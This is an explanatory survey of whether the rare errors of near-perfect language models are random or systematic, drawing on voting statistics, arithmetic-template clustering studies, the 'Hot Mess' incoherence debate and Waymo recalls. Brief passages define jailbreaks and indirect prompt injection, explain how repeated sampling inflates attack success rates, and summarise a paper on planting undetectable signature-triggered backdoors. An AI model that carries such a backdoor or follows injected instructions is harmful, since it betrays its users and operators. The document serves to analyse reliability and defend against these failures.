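# Are the rare remaining failures of highly reliable AI models random or systematically exploitable?

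## What separates a random failure from a systematic one?

Large language models now make very few mistakes on many tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists two models with perfect scores on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and another that scored 99.8%. Even models like these still fail sometimes, and how much the failures matter depends on whether they occur at random or on particular kinds of input. An operator can average out random errors, but not errors that recur whenever a certain kind of input appears. Anyone who learns what that input looks like can also cause those errors deliberately.

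Two models can both score 99.9% even if one fails randomly and the other systematically. Model A fails with probability 0.001 on every input, independently on each run. Model B always fails on the same 0.1% of inputs and never fails on the rest.

Suppose the operator runs each model three times on every input and takes the most common answer (a majority vote). Model A now goes wrong only when at least two of the three runs fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 3 in a million. Tripling the computation therefore cuts its error rate more than three-hundredfold. Model B returns the same wrong answer all three times on the same bad inputs, so its error rate stays at one in a thousand however many runs the operator adds.

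Suppose an attacker wants the model to fail. No input works better than any other against A, so the attacker can only keep trying, and the chance of at least one failure in n tries, 1 − 0.999ⁿ, passes one half at n = 693. Finding a first failure of B by trying random inputs takes just as long. But an input that makes B fail once will do so every time, and the attacker can share it with others, whereas a second failure of A is as hard to get as the first. B is easier to fix, though, because its maintainers can block or repair a bad input once they know of it, while A has no particular fault to repair. An attacker who needs one specific request to go wrong will also eventually succeed against A by repeating it, but 999 out of 1,000 requests will never make B fail.

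A few definitions make the contrast exact. The per-input failure probability, p(x), is the chance that the model fails on one fixed input x when someone runs it again and again. The error rate is the share of failures over a stated distribution of inputs, which makes it an average of p(x) weighted by P(x), the frequency with which each input turns up:

error rate = Σ P(x) · p(x)

For A, p(x) is 0.001 on every input. For B, it is 1 on a thousandth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, which gives the same sum. A failure region is a set of related inputs on which p(x) is far above the average. A failure is random if no feature of the input predicts it and it usually does not recur when the model runs on the same input again. It is systematic if it recurs on the same input or on recognisably similar ones.

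### A real model B

The best-known machine that behaved like model B was Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. It divided numbers using a lookup table in which five needed entries were missing. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) puts the error rate at one in every 9 billion random double-precision divisions, yet the chip got 4195835 ÷ 3145727 wrong every time. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) describes how the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that three different Pentium computers got the same division wrong, while his older machines got it right. Intel had already found the fault in its own tests and thought it trivial. Replacing the chips cost the company $475 million.

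Pratt also showed how much the error rate depended on the numbers being divided. He took whole numbers below 100, subtracted one millionth from each and divided the results by one another. About one in 400 of these divisions was wrong by at least one part in a million. The same chip had error rates of one in 9 billion and one in 400 on different distributions of inputs, so an error rate has no definite meaning unless the distribution is given.

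Software engineers build this dependence into their definition of reliability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adopts the American standard definition, which is the probability that software runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. Engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Any overall figure for its reliability at reading therefore depends heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

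Zhao also cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Engineers who care about ordinary reliability can reasonably leave such faults alone, because removing a hundred of them would prevent only 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. But the 5,000 years is an average over ordinary use, and someone who knows what triggers a fault can cause the failure immediately.

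Safety engineering has long made a similar distinction. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), divides failures into random hardware failures, which happen at unpredictable times as parts wear out, and systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin quotes both definitions and their notes in a post to a specialist mailing list, *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018). The notes add that engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures fairly well but not the rate of systematic ones, and that a tester can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause.

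"Random" in the standard "means that your kit breaks", as Ladkin puts it, and every other failure counts as systematic. Models A and B both fail systematically by that definition, since neither wears out. The statistical sense of "random" is the useful one for language models, because they have a source of chance that conventional software mostly lacks.

### Two sources of chance

A language model normally writes its answer by drawing each piece of text at random from probabilities that it computes, so the same question can produce a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. Chance thus enters a test at two points: in which input arrives, and in which answer the model happens to sample. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

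total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance between questions measures how much the model's expected score differs across questions. The variance within a question measures how much its score varies across repeated attempts at the same question. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the total variance is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the error rate. With μ = 0.001, the total is 0.000999 for both models, but all of it is within questions for model A and between questions for model B.

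Real models mix A and B. Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that sampling answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to sampling. This is good evidence that chance in the sampled answer accounts for much of what testers see. But these comparisons probably understate how B-like any single model is, because comparing two models on the same questions cancels the difficulty they share. Kim and colleagues studied models that almost always solve school arithmetic problems and found that their errors were strongly concentrated. One model made about 82% of its errors on problems that contained one particular fraction.

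### Clustered, findable, triggerable

Failures can be systematic without being exploitable by an attacker. Exploitability depends on three separate questions: whether the failures cluster, whether anyone can find the clusters with a practical amount of effort, and whether the finder can then trigger a failure at will.

The definition of model B doesn't specify whether its bad inputs are clustered. They might all contain the same fraction, so that finding one leads an attacker to the rest. They might also have nothing in common, in which case an attacker can reuse each bad input but can't use it to find others.

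Failures can also share an obvious feature and still be infeasible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a dishonest supplier could alter a model so that it misbehaves on inputs carrying a digital signature made with the supplier's secret key. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the altered and honest models differ, even with full access to the altered model. This guarantee depends on the assumptions that make digital signatures hard to forge. Because the supplier planted these failures deliberately, the result is not evidence about how ordinary mistakes are distributed.

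Knowing which inputs make a model fail doesn't always make it possible to trigger the failure. For example, a model may misread a certain pattern from a sensor inside a locked plant, but an outsider who knows this has no way to feed it that pattern. Chatbots have much less of this protection because anyone can type anything into them.

Most of the evidence on triggering comes from two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it is trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, which the agent then follows as if its user had given it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines prompt injection more broadly, as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted party's instructions, and calls the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection. An attack is universal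 if one fixed version works across many requests, and it transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one the attacker developed it on. An adaptive attacker changes each attempt based on how the system responded to the last one.

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which the attack works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published figures count the attacker's goals, and that a goal may count as met if any one of many attempts succeeded. If a method works on a request one time in a hundred, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In one published comparison that the paper examines, the winning method scored 89% with 392 sampled answers per request, while its rival scored 31% with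 one.

Their own experiment shows real models shifting from the B pattern toward the A pattern. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and varied the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how freely a model strays from its likeliest wording. As the temperature rose, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, and more of those that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. A tester who looked only at single attempts would scarcely have noticed this change, because their average success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures.

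### What a test score can establish

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, has the same difficulty. If testers ask each question once, they expect the same score from A and B, with the same scatter around it. To tell the models apart, they have to repeat questions. On a test of 10,000 questions, A fails about ten on each of two runs, almost certainly with no question in common. B also fails about ten on each run, but they are the same questions both times.

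That method needs failures, and collecting them from a highly reliable model takes many runs. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring an error rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs on random inputs. Testers often stop much earlier, before they have seen any failures.

If a model's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so after n clean tests the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to doctors who read reports of operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. Three thousand clean tests are compatible with a model that fails once in a thousand inputs. Even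 300,000 clean tests are compatible with one failure in 100,000, which would mean up to a thousand failures a day for a service that handles 100 million daily requests.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the inputs the model will receive in use. Running one input 3,000 times meets that condition for model A, because all its inputs are alike, but with model B the tester learns about only that one input. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, regard even a target of one failure in a thousand as demanding, because the testers must know the operational profile accurately and sample from it faithfully. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to reach the level that aviation requires, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

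The 3/n bound assumes that inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, and an attacker who chooses the inputs violates that assumption. The bound limits how often ordinary use will hit a failure region, but it doesn't rule out such a region or limit the failure rate under attack.

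## Do the ordinary mistakes of near-perfect models cluster?

Testing whether rare failures cluster requires many failures on inputs similar enough to compare. School arithmetic is convenient for this because a program can generate the problems and work out the right answers. Kim and colleagues built nine templates from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, leaving blanks for names, objects and numbers. In one template, a juggler has a certain number of balls. The model is told what fraction are golf balls and what fraction of those are blue, and has to work out how many golf balls are blue. Filling the blanks in every permitted way gives roughly 100,000 variants per template.

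Three fairly small models answered the variants: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kim and colleagues collected between 16 and 40 answers from each model to each variant, then drew from these to simulate majority votes of 4 to 24 answers. A variant counted as a failure if the vote was wrong or tied. For three model-template pairs, one value in one blank accounted for most of the failures.

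| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures | Share if failures were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Mixing sugar and water in a given ratio | Water part of the ratio is 1 | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Counting a juggler's blue balls | Blue fraction is 2/7 | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Counting fruit harvested from a field | Field size is 35 | 81% | 11% |

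In the written answers, Qwen often converted cups into spoons when the ratio contained a 1, though the problem didn't call for it. gpt-oss worked out 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24, though it handled most other fractions well. Gemini multiplied 35 by 43 incorrectly. Names, drinks and places, which shouldn't affect the arithmetic, were spread roughly evenly among the failures.

### Measuring the concentration

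Kim and colleagues measure concentration by total variation distance. Take one blank with m possible values, and let q(j) be the share of failures in which the blank holds value j. If the failures had nothing to do with that blank, each share would be about 1/m. The distance is

½ Σ |q(j) − 1/m|

which is the fraction of failures that would have to move to other values to make the shares equal. It is 0 when the failures are evenly spread. When one value has all of them it reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/m.

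The fruit problem allows nine field sizes and 60 numbers of fruit per unit of area, so the maxima for those two blanks are 0.889 and 0.983. Gemini reached both maxima with the largest vote, and every remaining failure involved the product 35 × 43.

The distance generally grows as the vote gets larger, because voting removes random failures and keeps systematic ones. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to one variant on 10% of runs and to another on 90%. With 15 answers per vote, the model fails on the first variant in about one in 30,000 votes and on the second almost always. Gemini's error rate on the fruit problem fell from 0.87% with four answers per vote to 0.13% with eight, but only to 0.095% with sixteen. At that rate, about 77 of the template's 81,000 variants fail. Only 150 variants contain 35 × 43, so the model still gets roughly half of those wrong.

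These percentages therefore describe the errors that remain after a vote, and someone who asks a question once will see a different mix of errors. Even if Gemini failed on all 150 variants containing 35 × 43, those variants would be only 0.19% of the template and about a fifth of the failures with four answers per vote. Some of the other failures are ties, which are more common in smaller votes, but most of the model's mistakes with four answers per vote had some other cause.

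### Learning where the failures are

If failures are concentrated, a tester can measure them with fewer runs by sampling more heavily where they occur. Kim and colleagues do this with the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s for estimating the probability of rare events. It starts by giving every value in each blank the same chance of selection, then repeats the following steps ten times:

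1. Draw a batch of variants using the current chances, and take a majority vote on each.
2. Keep the variants that failed. If none did, leave the chances alone and draw another batch.
3. Work out how often each value appears among the failures. Values that the method already favours will appear more often for that reason alone, so weight each failure by P/Q, its probability under even sampling divided by its probability under the current chances.
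4. Move the chances a tenth of the way towards those frequencies.

The tester then mixes in some even sampling, so that no variant becomes impossible to draw, and estimates the error rate from a sample of N variants:

error rate ≈ (1/N) Σ f(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if the vote on variant x fails and 0 if it doesn't. If a variant is 200 times as likely to be selected under the new chances as under even sampling, a failure on it counts for 1/200. Sampling bad inputs more often this way makes the estimate more precise without biasing it upward.

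Even sampling draws 35 × 43 once in 540 variants. If every failure in all ten rounds involved that product, about two draws in five would contain it by the end, even after mixing in 10% even sampling. For this pair, with 16 answers per vote, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than even sampling to reach the same precision. (Each test is a whole vote, so it still takes 16 answers.)

That was by far the largest saving. The next largest for any pair was a factor of 17, and most were below 10. The same settings saved almost nothing with four answers per vote, when Gemini's failures on the fruit problem were still widely scattered. The method can also only show the effect of the blanks that a tester chose to vary, so it can't identify wording that appears in every variant as the cause of a failure.

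### How far the finding reaches

The analysis excludes nine of the 27 model-template pairs because the model never failed in the available tests. In a tenth pair, Qwen's failures disappeared once the vote included eight answers. These are the most reliable combinations, so the study provides the least evidence about the models and tasks closest to perfection. Kim and colleagues expect that more testing may reveal patterns there too, but they haven't shown it.

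In the other 17 pairs, the largest distance for any blank ranged from 0.21 to 0.98. Kim and colleagues write that most of these distances reach 0.9, but only six do in their table. Accuracy in some pairs was also well below near-perfect. Qwen, for example, got 7.2% of one template wrong even with 16 answers per vote.

A small number of failures will look uneven by chance, but Kim and colleagues compare each set of failures with a perfectly even spread instead of a random one. This makes a large difference in some cases. On a problem about fog crossing a city, Qwen's error rate implies about 20 failures when each vote uses 16 answers. One blank in the problem has 70 possible values, and the failures' distance from an even spread across them is 0.914. Twenty failures scattered at random would hit about 17 or 18 of the 70 values and give a distance of about 0.75, so most of the 0.914 could arise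 by chance.

The failures in this example are still concentrated. A distance of 0.914 means that only six of the 70 values had failures. Two other blanks in the same problem have 12 values each, and their distances are 0.83 and 0.75, whereas random scatter would give about 0.30. Chance can't explain the three pairs in the table above either, but it probably accounts for part of the increase in distance with larger votes. With four answers per vote, Qwen had about 160 failures on the fog problem, and random scatter over the 70 values would have given a distance of only about 0.26.

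The inputs are also artificial. They are sampled evenly, so 2/7 appears as often as 1/2, which is unlikely to be true of the questions people ask. These error rates therefore don't carry over to ordinary use.

The templates build on GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark whose history shows how easy it is to misread errors on altered problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues rewrote 100 GSM8K questions with new names and numbers, making 50 versions of each. They reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions, and took this as evidence that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models using a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight.

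The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. After adjusting for this, the change was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. Larger numbers also predicted more errors in four models, but this effect was no longer significant when the models wrote code to do the calculation. So some of the errors were systematic, in that they followed a visible feature of the question, but they looked more like trouble with arithmetic than a general inability to reason. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to larger or newer ones.

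### Real failures behind wrong answer keys

Many of a good model's apparent mistakes on ordinary benchmarks are mistakes in the benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several models questions from 15 well-known benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Among 300 questions from GSM8K, they removed 26 as ambiguous or badly written and corrected the answer to one more. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On SVAMP, another set of simple arithmetic problems, it fell from 18.8 to 4.3.

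Developers had generally regarded a score of around 95% on such tests as good enough. They blamed the remaining errors on bad questions and moved on to harder benchmarks, so they had little reason to study the genuine failures. When Vendrow and colleagues read the models' reasoning on those failures, they noticed two recurring patterns, which they checked by generating more questions of the same kind.

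The first was a tendency to name the wrong event when a question gave two events and asked which happened second. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got more than 85% of the generated examples wrong, almost always by choosing the first event. Sometimes the model explained the order correctly, then gave the wrong answer. Other models had no trouble with these questions.

The other pattern is much harder to guess. When asked how many buses a school trip needed, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added an extra bus even though the division left no remainder. It did so on 20% of the generated problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors. It may have failed on each prime-answer problem in a fifth of its runs, or it may have always failed on the same fifth of those problems, as model B would.

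These patterns are good evidence that ordinary language models have failure regions, including some with no obvious connection to what makes a problem hard. They don't show how many of the models' errors fall in such regions. Vendrow and colleagues checked two patterns closely, and most of the individual errors they recorded may have had other causes.

### Current models on easy tasks

Vendrow and colleagues tested the leading models of January 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that changed details such as names, word order or layout but kept the same kind of task. Every model answered every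 prompt six times, so the results show whether a failure recurs on the same prompt and whether it extends to similar ones.

Failures often recurred on the same input. Kelly and colleagues counted a family of four prompts as reliable only if a model answered every prompt correctly on all four runs. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

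The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had almost no intermittent failures. It scored 97.8% with one attempt at each prompt and 97.9% with four. At a lower reasoning setting, it scored 94.9% with one attempt and again 97.9% with four. More reasoning seems to have had much the same effect on this model as a majority vote, removing intermittent errors and leaving the persistent ones.

But failures extended surprisingly little to similar inputs. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four prompts in a family were independent, it would have answered every prompt reliably in 77.4% of families. It actually did so in 80.5%, and the difference for the top 12 models was between 1.9 and 7.8 percentage points. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models failed, it failed on just one prompt, so a model that miscounts the mugs in one picture will usually count them correctly in a similar one.

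This is the strongest evidence here against neat clusters. Many of the failures were systematic in that they recurred on the same input, but knowing about one did little to help predict others. They resemble the failures of the version of model B whose bad inputs have nothing obvious in common.

The failures did cluster somewhat, though. When several models failed in a family, they tended to fail on the same prompt, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. Something about those prompts must make them difficult, even though people regarded all four in a family as versions of one task. The failures also shared some broad features. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. But 58% of the prompts included images, so this concentration is weaker than it sounds. Partly hidden or overlapping objects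 were involved in 16% of the cases in which a model failed a prompt.

Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of the models used during development had failed on it at least once in four tries, so the scores don't give error rates for everyday use. This selection may also have hidden some clustering. In an ordinary mix of tasks, most families would probably cause no failures, and a failure on one prompt would then be a much stronger sign that its variants would fail too.

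Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found both persistent and intermittent failures in a different area, the handling of unsafe requests. Four models answered about 225 fixed prompts three times each, and nobody adapted the wording to make them fail. The least reliable model failed on 31.9% of its answers, but about two thirds of the prompts had no failures in all three runs. If its failures had been equally likely on every prompt, only about a third of the prompts would have had none.

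Some prompts failed in all three runs. Others that had looked safe failed occasionally when Broadwater ran each prompt 20 to 100 times. These models were far less reliable than near-perfect ones, so the result mainly shows that the same model can have both persistent and intermittent failures.

Some surveys sort failures by the type of error instead of the kind of input, and these seem to find much stronger concentration. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a finding that two error types accounted for 86% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. One is Python's AssertionError, which in such a test usually means only that the program gave the wrong result, so knowing that it is common doesn't help predict which exercise a model will get wrong.

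### Driverless cars at closed roads

Driverless cars are an example from everyday operation. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

The same cars repeatedly had trouble with one kind of situation, highway construction zones. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 of them after at least 13 cases of cars driving into these zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work*, 2026). Some had driven past signs saying that the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo paused its freeway service and updated the software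 (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026).

A driverless car can have an excellent average safety record and still handle a particular kind of road badly. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Fortune reported that one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so these failures would not have affected its injury-crash rate.

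The 13 earlier cases don't show how likely a car was to enter a closure, because that also depends on how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly, which could be thousands. The November incident is harder to attribute to chance, because several cars made the same mistake at the same place. If each car independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of driving in, the chance that three given cars would all do so would be one in a billion.

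## Do mistakes become more random as models improve?

Many of the failures above recurred on the same input, but that could change as models improve. A mistake that a model makes every time is easier to find and correct than one it makes only occasionally, so the remaining errors may be mostly random. Some of the evidence above fits this view, such as Wang's finding about sampling noise and the large drop in Gemini's errors on the fruit problem when the votes got bigger.

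*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that these failures are random. In the study, which came out of a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, the researchers asked whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended or by acting erratically with no goal.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and a model answers 88 half the time and 92 the other half. Its average answer is 90, which is too low by 10, and its individual answers fall 2 either side of that average. The average squared error is (12² + 8²)/2 = 104, which splits exactly into two parts:

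error = bias² + variance = 10² + 2² = 104

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right one, and it reflects the mistake the model makes every time. Variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to their own average, and it reflects how much the result changes between runs. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

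error-incoherence = variance / error

In this example, error-incoherence is 4/104, or about 0.04. A model that answered 90 half the time and 110 the other half would have an error-incoherence of 1, because its average answer, 100, would be exactly right.

The measure describes what happens when a model answers one question repeatedly. It doesn't show whether the questions that cause errors have anything in common.

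### The case for noise

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on benchmarks including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and SWE-bench (500 tasks fixing real software). They collected at least 30 answers to each question and ran each software task 30 times.

Their most robust finding is that, on every task and with every model, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so to check whether difficulty explained this, they split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

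Deviations may add up over a long run unless something corrects them. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random slip at each step, it has a 63% chance of at least one slip in 1,000 steps, and where it slips will vary from run to run.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. A longer chain of reasoning could justify more of the available answers. The effect of length would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

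The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but less consistent on the hardest questions. Errors on the hardest questions also became less consistent with model size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer result on an artificial task. They trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell sharply as model size increased, while variance fell more slowly, so the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

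If the remaining errors are mostly variance, operators can reduce them by averaging several answers. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E and left the bias unchanged, so ten answers would remove about 90% of the variance. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for an agent because it can't undo an action and try again.

### When the usual answer is right

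In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data in October and reached a different conclusion about model size. They object to how the original study averaged answers.

Letters can't be averaged like numbers, so Hägele and colleagues turned each answer into a set of probabilities, with almost 1 for the chosen letter and one in a trillion for each of the others. For each letter, they then took the geometric mean of its n probabilities (the nth root of their product) and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If a model answers A eight times and B once, the geometric mean is about 0.05 for A and 0.00000000002 for B, so A has practically all the probability after rescaling. If A is right, the average answer is almost perfect and the bias is almost zero, so almost all of the error from the single B counts as variance.

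Graham and colleagues derive a simple approximation. If g is the share of answers that are right and m is the share that give the commonest answer, then for one question

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g)

When the most common answer is right, m and g are equal and the ratio is 1, whether the model errs on 40% of its runs or on one in a million.

Suppose a model answers two questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. It gets the first right 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time. For both questions, the table shows the approximation and four other measures that Graham and colleagues used.

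| Measure | Right 95% of the time | Right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Flip rate: how often an answer differs from the commonest one | 5% | 5% |
| Self-disagreement: how often two answers differ | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Entropy: how spread out the answers are, from 0 upwards | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lapse rate: how often the model errs on a question it usually gets right | 5% | Not counted |

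The model's answers vary equally on both questions, with the same flip rate, self-disagreement and entropy. But error-incoherence differs twentyfold because the model's most common answer is right on one question and wrong on the other.

For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all questions by the total error. For these two questions, that gives (0.05 + 0.05)/(0.05 + 0.95) = 0.10. If a better model gets both questions right 99% of the time, it departs from its usual answer only a fifth as often, but its error-incoherence is 1.

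Something similar seems to have happened in the real data. Graham and colleagues tested three model families on the hardest fifth of MMLU for each family. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest. The four other measures were lower for the largest model in every family, including Llama 3, and the same was true on GPQA. The larger models' answers varied less, and there were fewer questions on which they kept giving the same wrong answer. With fewer of those repeated errors, variance made up a larger share of the total error.

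The geometric mean isn't the only cause. Hägele and colleagues also calculated error-incoherence from squared differences between probabilities. If a question has two possible answers and a model answers correctly a fraction g of the time, the error on that scale is 2(1 − g) and the variance is 2g(1 − g). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals g, the model's accuracy on the question.

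There appears to be no published reply to this reanalysis, but Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the original study, did respond to an earlier criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) pointed out that a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent, though it almost never failed. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the measure describes the make-up of the errors, not their number.

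That is a fair defence of the definition, because a high score for a model that is right eight times out of nine correctly indicates that its errors are departures from its usual answer. But it doesn't justify inferring that models become more erratic as they grow. Sohl-Dickstein also wrote that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings where the study compared them. These were the artificial task and a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence or coherence. In the third setting, multiple-choice tests of real language models, the results were mixed even before the reanalysis.

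The finding about length is better supported. Accuracy was lower on the questions that took longer to reason about, and by the approximation above, lower accuracy alone would tend to reduce error-incoherence. But error-incoherence rose, which suggests that the answers did vary more.

### Errors that survive repetition

Other studies suggest that the share of repeatable errors can grow as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put science and trivia questions to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the answer the model gave with sampling switched off. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

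Most of these errors seem to be genuine, not the result of faulty answer keys. A faulty key could produce the same pattern, since a good model will keep giving a right answer that the key marks as wrong, but other good models would then give that answer too. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors.

Errors that repeat each time a model is asked are also hard for an operator to notice. Some error detectors sample several answers and treat disagreement as a warning sign. Tan and colleagues tested one such detector on science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, it scored 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for errors that repeated.

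Voting provides a more direct test of how much of the error is noise. If a model had a 5% chance of failing on every question, a vote among eight answers would cut its error rate below 0.1%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested voting with eight open models on MATH500. The four reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, got 95% to 96% of questions right with a single answer. Voting removed only about a quarter of their errors. Some of the rest may come from faulty answer keys or unusual formatting, but voting would have removed nearly all the errors if they were noise spread evenly across questions.

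Althoubi also tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the smaller model got 25 of the 500 MATH500 problems wrong at least twice in eight runs, down from 117 with it off. The remaining errors were more alike, with the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rising from 38% to 51%. This chance rose in all ten comparisons across five tests. The increase remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

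The two studies made different comparisons, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. Althoubi changed whether a model reasoned at all, while Hägele and colleagues compared the long and short runs that a reasoning model happened to produce. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Room to reason probably helps a model correct its slips, while an unusually long run may mean the model is struggling.

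The mix of random and repeatable errors therefore depends heavily on the task. On short questions with a definite answer, many of the errors that good models still make are repeatable. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in Kelly and colleagues' tests of easy tasks, made almost no intermittent errors. The case for random error is much stronger on long tasks, where an agent takes many steps and has many chances to make a mistake.

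### Very reliable models

As a model nears perfect accuracy, its error-incoherence depends on a few questions. Suppose a model always fails on 10 questions out of 10,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each of the others. On an average run it makes about 20 errors. Ten are on the questions it always gets wrong and the rest are random, so its error-incoherence is about 0.5. If its developers fixed those 10 questions, the score would rise to 1, even though none of the model's answers had become more random.

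A score near 1 still means that nearly all of the model's usual answers are correct, so a vote over enough of its answers would remove most of its errors. Models A and B from the first section score 1 and 0, respectively.

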